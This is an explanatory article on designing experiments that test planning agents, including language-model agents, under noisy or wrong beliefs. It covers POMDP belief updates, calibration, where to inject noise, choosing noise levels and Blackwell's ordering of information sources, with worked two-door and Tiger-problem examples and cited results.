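# Testing Planning Agents Under Uncertain Beliefs: Experimental Design and What Goal-Achievement Results Show

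## What the experiment measures

A planning agent is a program that chooses its actions by working out which are likely to achieve a goal. Some search over rules that a person wrote, some follow a policy that a neural network learned by trial and error, and a growing number are language models that write out their next step in words. All act on beliefs, meaning what the agent takes to be true of the world, often with a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* points out that an agent has no information about the world beyond what it remembers and observes.

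Researchers deliberately make an agent's beliefs worse and count how often it still reaches its goal. An agent's beliefs can be wrong because its memories are out of date or its sensors misread. For example, a delivery robot may believe a door is open because it was open an hour ago. Whether the parcel still arrives depends partly on the door and partly on how the robot plans when it is uncertain. The count is easy to produce but harder to interpret, because agents sometimes reach their goals with bad beliefs and miss them with good ones.

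### The planning loop

The agent observes, updates its beliefs, plans and acts. The action changes the world, and the next observation starts the cycle again. *Grounded in Imagination* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2026) shows one such cycle in a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. The robot is looking for chocolate and expects to find it in a cabinet. It opens the cabinet and finds it empty. The language model then rules out the cabinet, shifts probability to the shelf and sends the robot there.

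Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, split an agent that plans under uncertainty into two parts. A state estimator combines the old belief, the last action and the new observation into a new belief, and a policy uses that belief to choose an action. Either part can fail on its own, and Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, add that the agent may also prefer the wrong outcome. An observer may see the same bad move whether the agent has a wrong belief, has a wrong preference or fails to act on what it believes. Okcu and colleagues had the language model gpt-oss-20b walk through a small maze drawn in text, and they describe three steps at which it walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked. Three hand-picked cases can't show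 how often this happens, but they do establish that a failed run doesn't always come from a wrong belief.

Many language-model agents have no separate state estimator and keep their beliefs in a running text log or a memory file. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing memory systems store conclusions from noisy observations as fact. Such an agent therefore plans without any record of how uncertain those conclusions were.

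### Hidden states and the two-door task

The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O) that describes a world whose true state the agent never sees directly. A small task can show what each letter stands for. A prize is behind one of two doors, with equal chances. The agent may listen before it opens a door, and each sound indicates the correct door with probability q. The run ends when the agent opens a door.

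| Symbol | Meaning | In the two-door task |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | prize on the left, prize on the right |
| A | the actions | listen, open left, open right |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that action a turns state s into state s′ | listening leaves the prize where it is |
| R(s, a) | the reward for action a in state s | 1 for opening the door with the prize, otherwise 0 |
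| Ω | the possible observations | a sound from the left, a sound from the right |
| O(s′, a, o) | the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′ | after listening, q for the prize's side and 1 − q for the other |

The two-door task is a simplified form of the Tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. In the original, a tiger waits behind one door and a reward behind the other. The agent can listen for the tiger, and the sounds indicate the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. The agent receives +10 for opening the good door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 each time it listens. The two-door task removes the tiger and these payoffs and measures only whether the agent ends up with the prize. The experimenter decides how many sounds the agent may hear.

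Since the state is hidden, the agent plans on a belief state, written b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. Kaelbling and colleagues considered the obvious shortcut of keeping only the most probable state and found it insufficient in general: an agent has to take account of its own doubt if it is to stop and ask for directions at the right moment. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief in each state s′:

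b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of s′ after the action but before the observation. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and dividing makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Take q = 0.85 and suppose the first sound comes from the left. Beforehand the agent believes "left" at 0.5. A left sound has probability 0.85 if the prize is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right, so

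b′(left) = (0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.425 ÷ 0.5 = 0.85.

A second left sound starts from that belief:

b″(left) = (0.85 × 0.85) ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 ≈ 0.97.

A second sound from the right would have returned the belief to 0.5, because the belief in this task depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other.

Listening does not change the state, so T has no effect here. T matters when actions do change the state, as in an example from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent is in a corridor of four squares with the goal in the third, and is equally likely to be in any of the other three. It steps east, a move that works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it the wrong way, and it does not see the goal. Its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares change from one third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

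An explicit belief state can change what a language model does. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on the Tiger problem, with 40 runs per condition. Given only the latest sound, the model opened a door on its first turn in every run and got the reward in 32. When its prompt included the exact Bayes belief, it listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door and succeeded in 38 runs. When it instead kept a summary of its own beliefs in words, it again opened a door on its first turn and succeeded in 32 runs. The size of the gain is uncertain because the model succeeded in only 84% of a further 25 runs with the Bayes belief, though it usually listened first in those runs too.

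### Uncertainty, belief error and calibration

People who study planning under uncertainty easily run together three quantities that a test has to keep apart.

Uncertainty is how unsettled the agent's beliefs are. A yes-or-no belief is most uncertain at a probability of 0.5 and completely certain at 0 or 1. For beliefs spread over several states, the usual measure is entropy, H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log b(s). With two doors, entropy ranges from 0, when the agent is certain, to about 0.69 (in natural logarithms), when each door has a probability of 0.5. The formula does not include the true state, so entropy "does not measure correctness", as *InfoChess* (2026) notes in discussing a chess-like game with hidden kings.

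Belief error is the distance between the agent's degree of belief and the truth. In *Intention Progression under Uncertainty* (2020), Yao, Alechina and colleagues define the error for a single statement believed to degree c as 1 − c if the statement is true and c if it is false. A true statement believed at 0.6 has an error of 0.4. The Brier score, one of the measures in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), is the sum of the squared differences over the possible states, averaged over time. Both measures require the true state, which the experimenter, unlike the agent, can read from a simulator.

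An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its beliefs are true. Of the things a calibrated agent believes with 0.8 confidence, 80% are true. Calibration is a property of many beliefs taken together, so it can't be determined from a single belief.

An agent can be both uncertain and calibrated. In the two-door task, before any sound, the agent assigns "left" a probability of 0.5, and over many runs the prize is on the left half the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its uncertainty is at the maximum and its belief error is 0.5 on every run. After one sound at q = 0.85, the agent is still calibrated, and its error is 0.15 on the 85% of runs where the sound was right and 0.85 on the rest, which averages 0.255. After two sounds that agree, the average is about 0.06. As long as this agent stays calibrated, its uncertainty and average error fall together, which may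 be why people so often use one word for both.

The agent's uncertainty is no longer a reliable guide to its belief error when its model of the world is wrong. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the belief state gives the true probabilities because the state estimator uses a correct model. Suppose that the accuracy of the sounds, q, falls to 0.65 while the agent's model still assumes 0.85. Two agreeing sounds still take the belief to 0.97, but they now point to the prize only 78% of the time. In the other 22% of cases, the agent has very little uncertainty but a belief error of 0.97.

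Li and colleagues found many cases of this kind in their household robot, which ran on the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash. On six tasks, they compared the model's favored answers with the simulator's hidden state, counting only the rounds after the first relevant evidence arrived. The table shows the share of wrong answers among those the model held with at least 0.8 confidence, next to the share of episodes the robot completed.

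| Task | What the robot does not know | Confident answers that were wrong | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of labor | which items an unseen helper will deliver | 65.9% | 100% |
| Visitor intent | what a visitor will move | 65.2% | 100% |
| Food splitting rule | the rule for sorting foods into two groups | 56.5% | 76.7% |
| Trigger rule | what sets off a change in the house | 32.2% | 100% |
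| Meal composition | which meal the foods are for | 23.5% | 80.0% |
| Unstable storage | which storage spot loses items | 0% | 66.7% |

A completion rate of 100% does not show whether the robot's confidence was justified. The robot completed every episode of the two tasks where its confident beliefs were least accurate, and it did worst on the one task where they were never wrong. This does not suggest that bad beliefs help, because the tasks differ in difficulty. A robot that guesses wrongly which items the helper will bring can presumably still find out and fetch the rest. The probabilities were of some use for ranking options, since removing them raised the average number of rounds from 44.1 to 49.8 on the tasks where things move during the episode.

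*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) reports a similarly loose link between beliefs and behavior in other language-model agents, whose stated probabilities that a task was feasible did not by themselves predict useful behavior on the feasible tasks. Experimenters who want to study beliefs have to record them separately, as *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) does by tracking the belief's entropy and its accuracy against the hidden state.

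### The noise sweep

The basic experiment varies the noise while holding the agent and the tasks fixed. The experimenter picks a noise model, which is the rule for corrupting the agent's beliefs, observations or tool outputs, and runs a noise sweep by repeating the same tests at rising noise levels. At each level, the experimenter records the goal-achievement rate, which is the share of goals, or of runs, in which the goal holds in the world at the end, whether or not the agent believes it has finished. The experimenter then plots this rate against noise and compares the curve with the same agent's results when it receives the true state. This comparison is needed to distinguish failures caused by the noise from failures that would have happened anyway.

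In the two-door task with one sound allowed, an agent that opens the door the sound points to finds the prize with probability q. It always succeeds at q = 1, succeeds 85% of the time at q = 0.85, and succeeds half the time at q = 0.5, where the sound carries no information. An agent that guesses also finds the prize half the time, so a 50% success rate is no better than chance.

Yao and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind in simulation, on an agent with ten goals. With perfect information, the agent achieved an average of 9.58 goals. As the mean error in its beliefs rose from 0 to 0.7, the average fell steadily from 9.30 to 6.46. Yao and colleagues describe the sweep as varying the "degree of uncertainty", but they varied belief error, and above 0.5 a larger error means less uncertainty. A belief with an error of 0.7 is exactly as uncertain as one with an error of 0.3. The results therefore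 show how agents perform as their beliefs become more wrong, including some that are confidently wrong.

A comparison with perfect information can isolate the effect of noise only if the agent stays the same and nothing but the information changes. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control simulated walking bodies with part of the state hidden. More often than not, an agent with memory and partial information did better than a memoryless agent with the full state. The two had different neural networks, and that difference outweighed the difference in information.

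Two agents can also respond very differently to the same noise. In an early result on the Tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best plan at a reliability of 0.85 is to listen until one side is ahead by two sounds. At 0.65, the agent should wait for a lead of five. In the two-door task with no limit on listening, an agent that waits for a lead of two finds the prize 97% of the time at q = 0.85. If reliability drops to 0.65 and the agent keeps that plan, its success rate falls to 78%. If it switches to a lead of five, the rate is about 96%, but it needs about 15 sounds on average, compared with fewer than three for the old plan at 0.85. A plot of success against noise would show a steep fall for the agent that kept its plan and almost no change for the one that switched, but it would not show that the second agent knew about the worse sounds and was free to wait.

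Anyone planning a sweep therefore has to work out how to run it well, including where to add the noise and how many runs are enough. They also have to work out what they can conclude about the agent from the resulting curve, especially when every run took place in a simulator.

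## Choosing where the noise enters

A claim that an agent is "robust to uncertain beliefs" could mean that its planner makes sensible choices from bad beliefs, or that the whole agent copes with problems such as a dirty camera or a door that someone has closed since it last looked. An agent may succeed at one of these and fail at another, so experimenters need to choose which claim to test before they decide where to add noise. They also need to decide what the agent knows about the noise and whether the simulator generates it by the same rule the agent uses to interpret it.

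### Entry points

| Where the noise enters | What the experimenter changes | What the result tests |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | the stored degrees of belief | the planner alone |
| Observations | the sensor readings, before the agent interprets them | perception, belief updating and planning together |
| Tool outputs and messages | what another program or agent returns | the same chain, and how far the agent trusts its sources |
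| Effects of actions | how the world responds, or the agent's model of how it responds | predicting the results of actions and recovering from slips |
| The world after observation | facts that the agent has already recorded | allowing for old information and looking again |

The sweep by Yao and colleagues belongs in the first row, since it set the belief error itself. The results of such a test depend heavily on whether the agent can still gather evidence. The two-door agent waits for a lead of two sounds, which at q = 0.85 gives it a belief of 0.97 and a success rate of 97%. If the experimenter starts it with a belief of 0.85 in the wrong door, the agent listens, the sounds usually correct the error, and it still succeeds 82% of the time. If the starting belief in the wrong door is 0.97, the agent opens that door at once and fails every time.

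To corrupt beliefs directly, the experimenter needs access to them. The system that Chattopadhayay and Halder built makes this easy, because a separate program does the Bayes calculation and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities, not the log of past actions and observations. With the log, the model could compute its own belief and ignore the corrupted one, so a good result would no longer show that the planner copes with bad beliefs.

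When noise corrupts the observations, the agent may be able to compensate. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (1999), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, describe a robot whose sensor puts the nearest wall 3.1 meters away. The robot can't be sure of that distance, but it can take more readings. When such an agent fails, however, the fault may be in perception, updating or planning, and some tasks don't reveal certain faults. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction step, the sum over T in the belief update. Listening doesn't move the prize in the two-door task, so a program with this fault would still produce the right beliefs there, however noisy the sounds. Repeating the runs with the correct Bayes belief supplied directly can help locate a fault. If the agent then does well, the fault is in perception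 or updating.

Formally, a tool's answer is another observation, but many language-model agents have no estimate of how often a tool is wrong. AgentNoiseBench tests language-model agents with noisy tools. Suppose a program in the two-door task names the correct door 85% of the time. An agent that takes its answer as fact sets its belief in that door to 1, opens it and succeeds 85% of the time. Listening after the program answers would not help this agent, because under Bayes' rule a state with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever the agent hears.

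When actions are noisy, the experimenter has to separate the noise from the agent's model of it. Bacchus and colleagues distinguish the distance a robot tries to move from the distance it actually moves. For example, it may try to move 0.7 meters and travel 0.8. If the robot's model allows for such errors, its belief about its position spreads out with each step, but if the model assumes exact movement, the robot can become certain of a position it isn't in. Even with a correct model, if the agent in the two-door task opens the door it didn't choose one time in ten, its success rate can't exceed 90%, however much it listens.

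Old evidence is less valuable when the world changes after the agent has observed it. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) describes a version of the Tiger problem where two growls in a row count for less, because the state may have changed between them. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance after every sound that the prize moves to the other door. After two left sounds and the possible move that follows, the correct belief in "left" is 0.86. An agent that assumes the prize never moves would hold 0.97. The success rate can't exceed 90%, the same ceiling as with the slipping hand, so the rate alone would not show which kind of noise caused the failures. It is therefore safer to vary one entry point at a time before combining them.

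### What the agent knows about the noise rate

An agent may know the true noise rate, have to estimate it, or rely on a wrong figure. This can matter more than the noise itself. According to *Convex Is Back* (2025), the best plan for the Tiger problem, in both its one-game and its endless form, is to listen until the belief passes a threshold. The agent's assumed accuracy determines how quickly its belief reaches that threshold, and so how large a lead it waits for. The actual accuracy q determines how often the agent is right when it stops. For an agent that opens at a lead of k sounds, the chance of success is

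qᵏ ÷ (qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ).

The table applies this formula to the leads of two and five that Kaelbling and colleagues found best at accuracies of 0.85 and 0.65.

| Accuracy the agent assumes | Actual accuracy | Lead it waits for | Success rate | Average number of sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 2 | 97% | 2.7 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 2 | 78% | 3.7 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 5 | 96% | 15.2 |
| 0.65 | 0.85 | 5 | over 99.9% | 7.1 |

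Almost all of the loss in the second row comes from the agent's wrong figure for how reliable the sounds are, because an agent that knows the sounds are worse loses only about one percentage point. An experimenter who reported only the 78% might wrongly blame the noisy sounds. In this task, an agent that makes the opposite mistake and assumes the sounds are worse than they are takes longer but succeeds just as often.

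Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, ran such an experiment with agents that knew how the task worked but had a wrong figure for the accuracy of their observations. One task was the Tiger problem, with a true accuracy of 0.85. In the other, Diagnosis, the agent had to identify the right condition out of four, using two tests with a true accuracy of 0.80. The table shows the results for an agent that values information as well as reward, with 2,500 episodes per setting.

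| Assumed minus true accuracy | Tiger: success | Tiger: average reward | Diagnosis: success | Diagnosis: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 99.4% | 5.11 | 89.1% | −2.36 |
| −0.05 | 99.6% | 5.46 | 97.5% | −1.11 |
| 0 | 99.6% | 5.32 | 97.4% | −1.36 |
| +0.05 | 96.7% | 3.66 | 88.8% | −2.62 |
| +0.10 | 97.2% | 4.30 | 89.0% | −2.52 |

A wrong noise rate lowers success only when the error is large enough to change what the agent does, which may be why the Tiger results change in a single step. By the formula, at a true accuracy of 0.85, waiting for a lead of three gives 99.5% success and waiting for a lead of two gives 97.0%. The results are consistent with an agent that waits for a lead of three unless it overestimates its hearing accuracy, and then waits for a lead of two.

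Cooper and Velasquez conclude that underestimating test accuracy leads to excessive testing without drastically harming success. That holds for Tiger, but in Diagnosis an underestimate of 0.15 reduced success about as much as either overestimate did. Perhaps an agent that looks only three steps ahead stops testing when it thinks the tests are weak. A second agent, which planned for reward alone, scored between 87.9% and 89.0% on Diagnosis whether its estimate of test accuracy was too low, correct or too high. Even with the correct estimate, it did only about as well as the first agent did with an overestimate, so its steady scores don't necessarily show robustness.

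These tests changed only the agent's figure, not the observations themselves. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead held the plan fixed and let the true observation probabilities shift, as they might when a sensor loses its calibration. They calculated how large the shift could be before the plan's value (its expected total reward) fell by a chosen share in the worst case. For Tiger, a shift of 0.0031 was enough to lower the value by 5%, and 0.0469 was enough to lower it by 85%. The plan for RockSample, a task about collecting rocks of unknown quality, tolerated much larger shifts. It took a shift of 0.14 to lower the value by 5%, and no shift lowered it by more than 35%.

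Cooper and Velasquez call their Tiger agents "remarkably robust", while the calculation by Kraske and colleagues suggests that performance on the same problem is fragile. The results differ partly because they measured different things. If an agent waits for a lead of two and the accuracy drops from 0.85 to 0.80, its success rate falls only from 97% to 94%. With the original payoffs, its average reward falls from about 4.0 to 0.6, because each meeting with the tiger subtracts 100.

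A success count can also miss one of two kinds of error, as the simulated rover study by Kraske and colleagues shows. The rover chooses between a long safe route and a short corridor where it may get stuck in sand. When the corridor was passable, worse observations made the rover avoid it more often, but it still reached the target. When the corridor was impassable, misleading observations led it to enter and fail. Both errors came from the same sensor drift, but only the second lowered the success rate.

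If the agent has to estimate the noise rate, the experimenter must give it something to learn from. Opening the door in the two-door task reveals which sounds were right, so an agent that remembers earlier runs can count how often the sounds are right. It can also learn without opening a door by comparing pairs of sounds within a run, which agree 74.5% of the time at q = 0.85 and 54.5% of the time at q = 0.65. That difference reaches twice the sampling error only after about 25 pairs, far more than the agent hears in one run. The result therefore depends on whether memory carries over between runs and whether the noise rate stays the same. Longer tasks also need better estimates. *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration* (2018) bounds the loss from planning on an estimated model, and the model error allowed by that bound shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

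### When the agent and the simulator share a noise model

Experimenters may naturally use the same noise model to generate a simulator's observations and to interpret them inside the agent. If sounds in the two-door task are independent and 85% accurate, and the agent's update assumes exactly that, Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities, so the agent is calibrated before the first run. Its success rate can then show whether it plans well from correct probabilities, but not whether it would have had them outside the simulator. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran such a test when they gave the belief program the true model and obtained 38 successes in 40 runs with the exact Bayes belief.

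Researchers who reconstruct hidden causes from measurements, such as the inside of a body from electrical readings, call this mistake an "inverse crime". *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) credits the term to Colton and Kress, who coined it for using the same model to create artificial data and then to work backwards from them. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) gives the usual objection, that this may artificially decrease the error of the method. Data made by the model lack the effects in real measurements that the model leaves out.

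The problem can remain even when the average accuracy matches the agent's assumption. Suppose the sounds are perfectly accurate in half of the runs and 70% accurate in the other half. The average is 85%, as the agent assumes. But an agent that opens at a lead of two succeeds 92% of the time instead of 97%, because it stops listening too soon in the bad runs.

The gap can be much larger. In *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020) planned the movements of a simulated spacecraft that had to avoid other objects in orbit. They computed plans from single fixed probabilities, then evaluated them in a model where the chances of locating objects correctly and of reaching the intended orbit could range from 0.50 to 0.95. Every plan failed its target in the second model, and the probability of a close encounter was up to 60 percentage points higher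 than with plans that allowed for the range. This was a worst-case analysis, so a typical loss would probably be smaller. It also varied sensing and action together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the increase.

Tests with a shared model are still useful. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for electrical imaging of the body, describes them as a natural first step. If an agent fails even when its noise model is exactly right, it has a bug or a weak planner that can be found before adding a mismatch. Wirgin goes further and defends such tests, known as the inverse crime, as a way to learn what the data can't determine. In one example, a reflected wave of a single frequency fits infinitely many mirror positions, even with a perfect model, and a second frequency identifies the true one. Similarly, if an agent with a perfect model can't tell two states apart, the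 task may need another kind of observation.

A second defense is that comparisons may hold even if the absolute scores don't. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) trained and tested its networks on images from one artificial process, then varied the blur in the test images and found that the ranking of the training methods held. That isn't guaranteed in planning experiments. Kraske and colleagues compared two rules for inspecting parts, one designed for a machine with 99% accuracy and one for a machine with about 90%. Each rule let through roughly one faulty part in a hundred at the accuracy it was designed for, so matched tests would rate them as equal. The rule designed for the poorer machine tolerated much more additional measurement error.

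The usual remedy is to generate the test data differently. For electrical imaging, *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* recommends an independent model of the physics. *AdjointFlow* (2026), which reconstructs hidden structures from scattered waves, trains on data from one numerical scheme and tests on data from less accurate versions of it. For a planning agent, the experimenter can keep the agent's update rule and draw the observations from a different rule, such as the one above with good and bad runs. Reporting the matched and mismatched results side by side shows how much the agent's performance depends on having the right model.

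However, a matched model doesn't always give an agent its best score. *QMDP-Net* (2017) reports an experiment with a planner that assumes all its uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so it doesn't choose actions just to gather information. With the correct rewards, it solved 63.2% of runs in a maze, often getting stuck in one place. With deliberately wrong rewards that penalized staying put and turning right more heavily, it solved 93.0%. The wrong model happened to offset a flaw in the planner. A higher score with a mismatched model therefore doesn't show that the agent handles uncertainty well, and is a reason to examine the planner.

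### Errors from a real perception system

Experimenters can also take the errors from a real perception system. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge from photographs whether facts such as "the drawer is empty" were true, false or unknown. A conventional planner then worked from those judgments. When a plan depended on an unknown fact, the planner added a step to look, assumed the most convenient answer, and made a new plan if the next photograph contradicted that assumption.

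Each task ran ten times in a simulator that returned real photographs after each action. When everything was visible, the system moved cups into a box in every run. It succeeded in 80% of runs when it had to open a drawer and clear out whatever was inside, and in 70% when it had to find sealed boxes and weigh them to identify the empty ones. The best of the other methods, which used the same model without explicitly tracking what was unknown, succeeded in 10% and 0% of runs on those two tasks.

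The perception errors in this test came from GPT-4o itself, not from the simulator, so the perception side avoids the inverse crime. The planner's noise model was also plainly wrong, because it assumed perfect observations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores perceptual noise. As a result, the planner can choose to check a fact only while that fact is unknown. If GPT-4o wrongly judges a drawer to be empty, the planner has no action for looking again, although a later picture may happen to correct the mistake. The planner's action model was much closer to the simulator, where actions followed a fixed map of states, so the success rates are little evidence of how the system would handle dropped cups or stuck drawers. Zhao and colleagues also demonstrated the system on Spot, a four-legged robot, but gave no success rate for it.

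With real errors, the experimenter can't vary GPT-4o's error rate to run a sweep, and the success rates don't separate runs that failed because of a misread photograph from runs that failed for other reasons. One way around this is to compare the system's judgments with the truth, record how often it gets each kind of fact wrong, and then inject errors of those kinds at chosen rates.

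## Choosing the noise levels

A sweep of injected error rates can miss the effect of noise if every rate is so low that all agents succeed or so high that they all fail. The rates also determine what a drop in goal achievement means, because noise can either reduce an agent's information or mislead it.

### Accuracy and information

The obvious parameter in the two-door task is the accuracy of the sounds, q, and an experimenter might test it at 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. These are equal steps in accuracy but very unequal steps in information. The information in a sound is the average drop in the entropy of the agent's belief when it hears one. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and one bit settles which of two equally likely doors hides the prize. The belief has an entropy of 1 bit before the first sound. Afterwards it gives one door a probability of q and the other 1 − q,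 so the information is

I(q) = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

The table applies this formula and adds two measures of how much the noise hinders an agent that knows q. One is the best success rate it can reach with exactly nine sounds, by going with the majority. The other is the average number of sounds it hears if it waits for the smallest lead that gives at least 95% success.

| Accuracy q | Bits per sound | Best success rate with nine sounds | Average sounds for at least 95% success |
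|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.71 | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.39 | 99.4% | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 95.1% | 5.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.07 | 82.8% | 15.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.007 | 62.1% | 136 |

The step from 0.95 to 0.85 removes 0.32 bits per sound, while the step from 0.65 to 0.55 removes only 0.06. But those 0.06 bits are about nine-tenths of the information each sound carries at 0.65, so the agent needs nine times as many sounds to make up for the loss.

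The right spacing therefore depends on how many sounds the agent can listen to. With one sound, the success rate equals q, so equal steps in accuracy suit the task. With nine sounds, the top two levels give almost the same success rate, and most of the drop comes at accuracies below 0.75. With no limit on listening, an agent could keep its success rate high at all five levels, and the effect of noise would appear only in the number of sounds it used.

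Spacing the noise levels equally in information leaves a gap where the nine-sound curve is steepest. Levels of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 bits correspond to accuracies of 0.97, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.76, with none between 0.76 and 0.5. A short pilot at a few widely spaced levels is a safer guide. The experimenter can then add levels where success changes fastest, and should settle on all the levels before the main runs so that the results can't influence the choice.

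### End points and solvability

A sweep usually needs one level with no noise and another where the signal carries no information. The setting that removes all information depends on the kind of noise. *Uncertainty affects planning effort, but not plans* (Lei and Ma, 2024) reports two experiments in which people, rather than programs, moved down a triangle of treasure chests to collect points. In one experiment, a chest could give a random number of points instead of the number printed on it, with a probability set at five levels from 0 to 100%. In the other, the game could reverse a player's move, left for right. The five levels ran only from 0 to 50% because reversing half the moves already makes them completely random.

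The players knew the noise rate. At 100% noise in the first experiment, the printed numbers were uninformative and every path was worth the same on average, yet players still favored paths with higher printed totals. This mistake was visible only in their choices, because it didn't affect their average scores. Testing at 100% noise can therefore expose an agent that treats noise as evidence, provided that the experimenter records the agent's actions as well as its success.

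The accuracy at which the sounds carry no information also depends on the number of possible answers. With four doors, and errors equally likely to indicate any of the wrong ones, it would be 25%. Sounds that were 50% accurate would still carry about 0.21 bits.

Experimenters should also work out the best score any agent could get at each noise level. With nine sounds at q = 0.55, that ceiling is 62%, so an agent that scores 60% is doing nearly as well as possible, but a fixed pass mark of 80% would count it as a failure. In a small task, experimenters can calculate the ceiling. In a larger one, they can run a strong planner with the correct noise model and use its score as a lower bound on the ceiling.

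Noise in the actions or the world can make the goal impossible to achieve, even for an agent that knows the true state. Experimenters can check for this by giving the agent the true state at every level of such noise, not just the lowest. Language-model agents need a similar check, since a corrupted tool output may remove the only copy of a fact the task requires.

### Blackwell's ordering

A sweep is easiest to interpret when each level is worse than the one before for every purpose, not just by one measure. Blackwell (1951) worked out what this requires in *Comparison of Experiments*, where "experiment" means any source of evidence about a hidden state, which would include a sound in the two-door task. One experiment is more informative than another if a decision maker can use it to get any result that the other makes possible, whatever the choices and payoffs.

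Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the second source is a scrambled copy of the first. Scrambling means changing the signal at random, by a rule that depends on the signal but not on the hidden state. For example, reversing each sound with probability 2/7 at q = 0.85 lowers the accuracy to 0.85 × 5/7 + 0.15 × 2/7 = 0.65. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) explain in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that scrambling can't help because an agent with the clean signal could always scramble it and then act exactly as it would have on the noisy one.

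Conversely, if one source is more informative for every purpose, the other must be a scrambled copy of it, though this is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it for two hidden states in his 1951 paper. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with the case of finitely many outcomes and removes that restriction, so the result also covers continuous readings such as distances. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) applies the ordering to plans with many steps. In a POMDP, scrambling the observations never lowers the best policy's total cost if nothing else changes.

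If each noise level in a sweep further scrambles the readings from the level before, the best possible agent can never do better at a noisier level. When the measured success rate rises with noise, the cause may be sampling error. With 100 runs per level and a success rate near 80%, each point has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small increases are common. If the rise persists with more runs, the agent probably has a flaw. For example, a planner that gets stuck repeating one move might do better when a wrong reading breaks the loop.

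However, this guarantee applies to the quantity the agent maximizes, which may not be the success rate. In a single game of the Tiger problem with its original payoffs and an accuracy of 0.90, the best plan is to wait for a lead of two, which succeeds 98.8% of the time and earns 6.2 on average. At 0.85, the best plan is to wait for a lead of three, which succeeds 99.5% of the time but earns only 5.2. (Kaelbling and colleagues found a lead of two at 0.85, but for an endless series of games in which later rewards count for less.) The success rate rises with the noise because an agent that is working correctly listens longer when the sounds are less reliable. An experimenter who sees such a rise should check the average reward before looking for a bug.

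A signal that carries fewer bits is not necessarily worse for every purpose. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, the more informative signal must reduce expected uncertainty at least as much by every concave measure, and entropy is only one of these. Rauh and colleagues constructed a case in which changing a sensor's input removes information but improves decisions. The world has three states. No action earns a reward in state 0, and a different action earns one in each of states 1 and 2. The sensor always reads low in state 0 and high in state 2. In state 1 it reads low a third of the time and high otherwise.

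Now suppose that noise upstream of the sensor mixes up states 0 and 1, so that the sensor measures one or the other at random. In state 1 it then reads low two-thirds of the time, so an agent that responds to a low reading with the action for state 1 chooses correctly in that state twice as often. Its expected payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.5, even though the information in a reading falls from 0.66 to 0.31 bits. Blackwell's guarantee doesn't apply because the noise changed what the sensor measured and wasn't added to its readings.

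Krishnamurthy (2018), in *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP*, describes a network with the same problem. Each layer passes on a distorted version of its input, and the agent reads one layer through a noisy sensor. Reading a more distant layer adds noise, but the result isn't always a scrambled copy of the nearer reading. Agents that rely on messages from other agents may also have this problem. Symmetric yes-or-no signals avoid it because, from 0.5 upward, higher accuracy always makes them more informative. With three or more states, it is safer to create each noise level by scrambling the sensor output from the previous level.

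### Signals that are wrong more often than right

By Blackwell's test, one yes-or-no signal about two states is at least as informative as another if the range between the two beliefs it can produce contains the other's range. A sound that is wrong 30% of the time moves the belief in "left" from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3. A sound that is wrong 70% of the time produces the same two beliefs in reverse, so the sounds are equally informative, at 0.12 bits each. An agent that knows the error rate opens the door that the second sound points away from.

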